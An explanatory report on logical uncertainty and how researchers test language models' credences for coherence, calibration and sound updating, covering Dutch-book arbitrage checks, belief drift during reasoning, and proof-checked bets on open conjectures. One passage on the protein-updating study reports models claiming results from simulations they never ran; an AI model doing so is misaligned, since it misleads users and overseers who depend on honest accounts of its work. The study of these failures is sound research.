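Heuristic estimators are attractive mainly because an auditor could rerun one on the recorded arguments and get the same number. Even without the program, the auditor could give a system the same arguments in a different order, repeat one, or add an irrelevant one, and count any change in the estimate as a breach. This test takes minutes, whereas no finite record can show a breach of the logical induction criterion. But the record contains only the arguments the system used, so to detect cherry-picking the auditor would also need a log of the arguments the system considered and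 left out.

A finished estimator would also determine exactly how to respond to each new argument. The six properties do not determine this, since two estimators could satisfy all of them and still combine the same arguments differently. The properties also do not fix the initial estimates. Christiano and colleagues would give each possible value of an unknown digit a credence of 1/10, but this is a judgement about what is reasonable. The formal requirements about constants, sums and proofs would allow a credence of 0.99 that the remote digit of π is 7, just as Hacking's axioms do.

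Anyone with an argument the estimator hasn't used can profit by betting against the estimator. If it gives the small circuit a 47% chance of outputting 1, a bettor who has noticed the shared inputs can sell it bets that pay $1 when the output is 1, charging 47 cents for each and paying out 25 cents on average. The system can stop the losses by adding the missing argument to its list, but it must first find that argument or be given it.

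## What tests of language models show

Most AI systems that people consult today are language models, which learn to produce text from enormous numbers of examples. Nobody built them to follow any of these theories, so a developer can only measure how well their answers fit the requirements. A tester can ask a model for its credences in sentences with obvious logical relations and look for a Dutch book. A tester can also check whether credences agree between conversations, whether they change as conditionalization requires, and whether about 80% of the claims given credence 0.8 are true. These tests can't check the logical induction criterion, because no finite record can show a violation of it.

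### Three meanings of a model's credence

Researchers use "credence" or "confidence" for three different things in a language model. One is the number it states when asked for a probability. Another is how often it gives a particular answer when asked the same question many times. The third is the credence that would explain the bets it accepts and the decisions it makes.

A model's stated credence, the frequency of its answers and its betting behaviour can differ without any fault in the model. Suppose a model states a credence of 0.7 in a conjecture. If someone asks only whether the conjecture is true, the sensible answer is "yes" every time, rather than 70% of the time. The model may also refuse a favourable bet because its developer trained it to discourage gambling.

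Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained a model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads, and compared the chances it stated with the frequencies in its flips, which ought to match. For half of the coins, the training data included the chance of heads; for the rest, it included only sequences of flips. The model learned to flip the second group at about the right rates but could not report those rates. For 40 of them, its stated chances fitted its own flips worse than using the same average for every coin. The researchers then rewarded the model for stating chances that fitted its flips. On ten coins left out of this extra training, the fit (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64.

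Agreement among sampled answers is not always a better guide to correctness than a model's stated confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, a right answer got a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 71% of the time, and 81% of the time when the stated figures came from eight runs. Agreement between two runs separated them only about 70% of the time, less often than stated confidence did with the same number of runs. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. Which of the two looks better can depend on the method of comparison, even for the same answers.

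Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models how probable it was that a patient had a condition, and asked for a diagnosis in a separate conversation. If the stated probability summed up everything the model had gathered about the patient, adding the diagnosis would not improve predictions of who was ill. A statistical test found extra information in the diagnoses for every model and every set of patients, though usually only a little. Adding the diagnosis cut prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model.

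Smolin and Wilder (2026) used a broader test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They put 16 prompts to each model about each of 500 cases, in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet at stated odds. They estimated a single number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Stated probabilities were also fairly good measurements of that number. It seems reasonable to treat such models' stated probabilities as credences, but a tester should check whether this holds for weaker models.

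Bets are also imperfect evidence of credence because they depend partly on what the bettor wants. According to *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that models tend to use their own preferences instead of the ones a user specifies. A refused bet may therefore reveal little about the model's credence.

### An arbitrageur's profit

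Most tests of coherence take the probabilities a model states and calculate how much a bettor could make from them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes ten such checks for forecasts of future events. One check compares a claim with its negation, and another compares two wordings of the same claim. An imaginary bettor trades with an automated market that opens at the model's credences. Under the market's rules, the bettor makes more from errors near 0 and 1. For example, credences of 0.89 in a claim and 0.01 in its negation yield over five times the profit of 0.5 and 0.6, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1. A model fails a check if the bettor can make at least as much as from 0.5 and 0.6. On questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks and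 56% of the rewording checks.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen newer models. They gave each model the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges, or in some combination of them. They asked about each of the 14 such events in a new conversation. They then used a linear program to find the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee, which equals the rate of incoherence that Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane developed in the 1990s.

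In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to one middle range, 0.3833 to the other, and 0.8167 to the two combined. The separate figures add up to 0.7833. A bettor who buys a $1 bet on each range and sells one on the combination makes 3.3 cents, or 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock does.

On average, the guaranteed profit was 0.2 cents per dollar for the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions to GPT-OSS-120B:

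- Profits rose when they added questions that linked two stocks or several days.
- Irrelevant remarks also raised them, in some cases about tenfold. The remarks included "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70%.
- Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times.
- When the model answered all 14 questions at once, the profit almost disappeared.

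In another variation, Andrews and Sarkar added a count of how many of the 60 returns fell in each range. A logically omniscient forecaster would gain nothing from the count, since it follows from figures already in the prompt, but it made this model more coherent. Telling the model to do the counting itself made it much less coherent, perhaps because it counted differently in different conversations.

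*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports a similar gap between asking questions separately and asking them together. The researchers gave three models 30 sets of related questions about future events in politics, technology and other areas. When each question had its own conversation, the models were open to a Dutch book on more than half of the sets in almost every category. When a model answered a whole set in one conversation, the number of such sets fell to three out of 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one for Gemma 4.

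Elga and Rayo's theory allows this pattern because it requires coherence only within one situation. But a bettor can exploit the model by opening several conversations. Asking related questions together is an easy remedy when someone knows which questions are related. The relations were obvious in these tests, but they would be much harder to spot between two conjectures about prime numbers.

### Drift during reasoning

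A model that reasons without looking anything up gets no new outside evidence, so any change in its credence comes from thinking. Under Staffel and De Bona's principle, its present credence should be an average of the credences it might come to have. The model violates this principle if a tester can predict from its first credence which way the later ones will move. Statisticians call a quantity with no predictable drift a martingale.

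In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an internet forum, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. A separate model judged how confident each stage of the reasoning sounded, which is a different measure from the three kinds of credence. The researchers then calculated how strongly the current belief predicted the next change in belief. A score of 0 means that the current belief did not predict the change, and a positive score means that beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned.

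When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject had positive scores. The average score was 0.04 for forecasting and 0.10 for contested opinions. If the score is 0.1 and a belief of 0.5 shows no drift, each step moves other beliefs 10% further from 0.5 on average. A belief of 0.8 would then rise to 0.83 after one step and about 0.98 after five, even if the arguments on each side were equally good.

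A positive score does not show whether the later beliefs were too extreme or the first one was too cautious. In forecasting, higher scores went with less accurate predictions, which suggests that reasoning made the models overconfident.

He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, so their finding may not hold for current systems. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses a different test, in which a model answers a question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. The average prediction drifted at first and then mostly settled. Supplying some answers at the start reduced the drift.

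### Working out what the evidence implies

Filbry and colleagues also tested updating, using problems about invented proteins. Each problem gives eight kinds of protein, six experiments, starting credences, and everything needed to calculate the probability of each result for each protein. After an experiment, the correct new credences follow mathematically from what is already in the prompt. This is therefore partly a test of logical learning, since a logically omniscient agent would not need to work out the answer.

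Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models did badly. Their final credence in the true protein averaged more than 30 percentage points below that of a program which updated exactly and chose its own experiments. With reasoning on, the three models that offered it came close to the exact credences, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as successfully as the program did.

In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but could not run the simulation. Filbry and colleagues found that models in this position sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini could write and run code, it simulated the problem properly and matched the exact program. The invented results are worse than Bob's mistake about the swing, because no calculation took place. A developer could prevent this by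 letting a model update on a calculation only when there is a record that a program ran it.

Training can also improve how models update their beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to infer something hidden from a few observations. Training on the outputs of an ideal Bayesian program made the model behave almost like that program, and worked better than training on the true answers. One likely reason is that a true answer can go beyond what the observations support, so it does not show the model how uncertain to be.

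*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) cites work by Qiu and colleagues in which similar training also improved performance on new tasks. The method needs a teacher that can calculate the right credences. Such a teacher exists for the proteins, but nobody has one for unproved theorems, and most theories of logical uncertainty do not imply that there is a single right credence.

### Does coherence improve accuracy?

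More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Across fifteen models, Andrews and Sarkar found a correlation of 0.91 between the rankings by coherence and by accuracy. Paleka and colleagues found correlations of 0.49 to 0.85 for their ten checks combined, but the correlations for individual checks varied widely. On one set of questions, models that did better on the negation check were somewhat less accurate.

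Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that put related questions to GPT-4o mini and adjusted the answers until a bettor could no longer profit from inconsistencies among them. The adjusted forecasts were more coherent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and they were not reliably more accurate.

The stock example suggests why. The nearest coherent credences to 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 are about 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806. Adopting them reduces the total squared error whatever the stock does, as De Bona and Staffel's result implies, but only by about 0.0004. In the same study, the average squared error on a single forecast was about 0.2. Removing a small incoherence leaves most of a forecaster's error in place, because most of it comes from not knowing what will happen.

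Training a model for accuracy seems to improve its coherence more than training for coherence improves its accuracy. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model trained by reinforcement learning to forecast events. After training, its violations on Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage measure fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the check for "and", but it did worse on the check for negation.

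A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have incoherent credences. Suppose a test contains 50 claims along with their negations, and 25 multiple-choice questions with four options each. That makes 200 sentences, of which 75 are true. A model that gives every sentence a credence of 0.375 is perfectly calibrated on this test, but its credences in a claim and its negation add up to 0.75, and its credences in a question's four options add up to 1.5, when both sums should be 1.

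In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found that language models gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time. Common methods of improving calibration left these inconsistencies unchanged.

Andrews proposes using the bettor's guaranteed profit as a penalty during training, which would not require anyone to know the outcomes. But a model can avoid the penalty by becoming certain of an arbitrary answer, as with the remote digit of π. Andrews accepts this and recommends the penalty only alongside other kinds of training.

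### Bets that a proof checker can settle

Hacking's bets on mathematical statements pay out when someone finds out whether the statement is true. A proof checker is a good way to settle such bets because nobody has to take the word of whoever claims to have won. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) used the proof checker Lean for this purpose in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*

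In August 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to pick 100 unsolved problems from geometric analysis, each of which it gave at least an even chance of settling. It stated a probability of success for each problem and then spent about three weeks on the list. Removing problems that someone had already solved or that had faulty statements left 87. The model had settled nine of these, while its stated probabilities implied that it would settle about 54.

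| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated probability | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 37.5% |
| 0.90 or more | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |

If the model had bought a $1 bet on success in each case, paying the probability it gave, it would have spent $53.67 and won back $9. Its average squared error was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time or the roughly 0.09 by answering 0.1. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible way of simplifying a problem for a complete proof.

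The stated probabilities were still useful for comparing problems. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher probability about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of several kinds of task, also reports that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, adds that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse.

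A Lean proof was not enough to settle every bet. For two of the problems that Khaitan and colleagues removed, the model answered the questions correctly as written, but only because they left out a condition. In one, it could set a number to zero, which made the equation trivial. A judge that checked only the formal proof would have accepted both answers. To guard against this kind of error, one model translated each formal statement back into English and another compared the translation with the original conjecture. Some of the proofs also assume geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet contain.

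The probabilities in this experiment were that the model would settle a conjecture either way, not that the conjecture was true. Someone may be 99% sure of a conjecture and have no hope of proving it. A tester could ask for both probabilities before each attempt and use the checked results to score the ones about truth. Only conjectures that someone settles could be scored, and these are probably easier than the rest, so good calibration on them might not carry over.

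### Is the extra thinking worth its cost?

In Khaitan and colleagues' experiment, the model solved four of the 17 problems with a stated probability of at least 0.75, or about one in four, and five of the other 70, or one in 14. Starting with the highest-ranked problems could therefore have saved someone with a limited budget a good deal of computing.

Deciding whether to attempt a problem requires more than a ranking. Under Pettigrew's rule, an agent should calculate if the expected gain is greater than the cost. If an attempt costs $1,000, then at the model's average stated probability of success, 0.617, it is worthwhile when a solution is worth more than about $1,620. At the actual success rate, a solution would have to be worth more than about $9,700. A system that applied the rule using its own credences would therefore make many attempts that were not worth the money. The experiment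 had no fixed budget for each problem, so it does not show whether the model gave up at the right time.

The protein problems provide more direct evidence of waste. Filbry and colleagues found that models that had reached the correct answer typically went on checking it for thousands of redundant tokens (words or parts of words). Some checking is sensible, because these models' mistakes were mostly slips in arithmetic, but another check is less useful each time the answer comes out the same.

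The benefit of extra computing also depends on the subject. In the study of stated confidence over repeated runs, going from one run to eight improved the separation of right and wrong answers by 10 percentage points in mathematics, but only 4 or 5 in other sciences and the humanities. A system that used the same number of runs for every question would use too few for mathematics or too many for the other subjects.

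### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, and should not express more or less confidence than it has. The Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, says that they should express uncertainty when this would affect what the user does. It lists limits of both knowledge and reasoning among the causes of uncertainty. Uncertainty caused by limits of reasoning is close to logical uncertainty, but neither document uses that term or specifies how to measure compliance.

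The two demands in Anthropic's document also need different tests. A tester who wants to know whether Claude overstates its confidence has to compare what it says with some other sign of its credence, such as its decisions, as Smolin and Wilder did. Testing calibration requires comparing what it says with the truth. A model that sincerely expected to solve 62% of a list of conjectures, but solved 10%, would be poorly calibrated even though it had not overstated its confidence.
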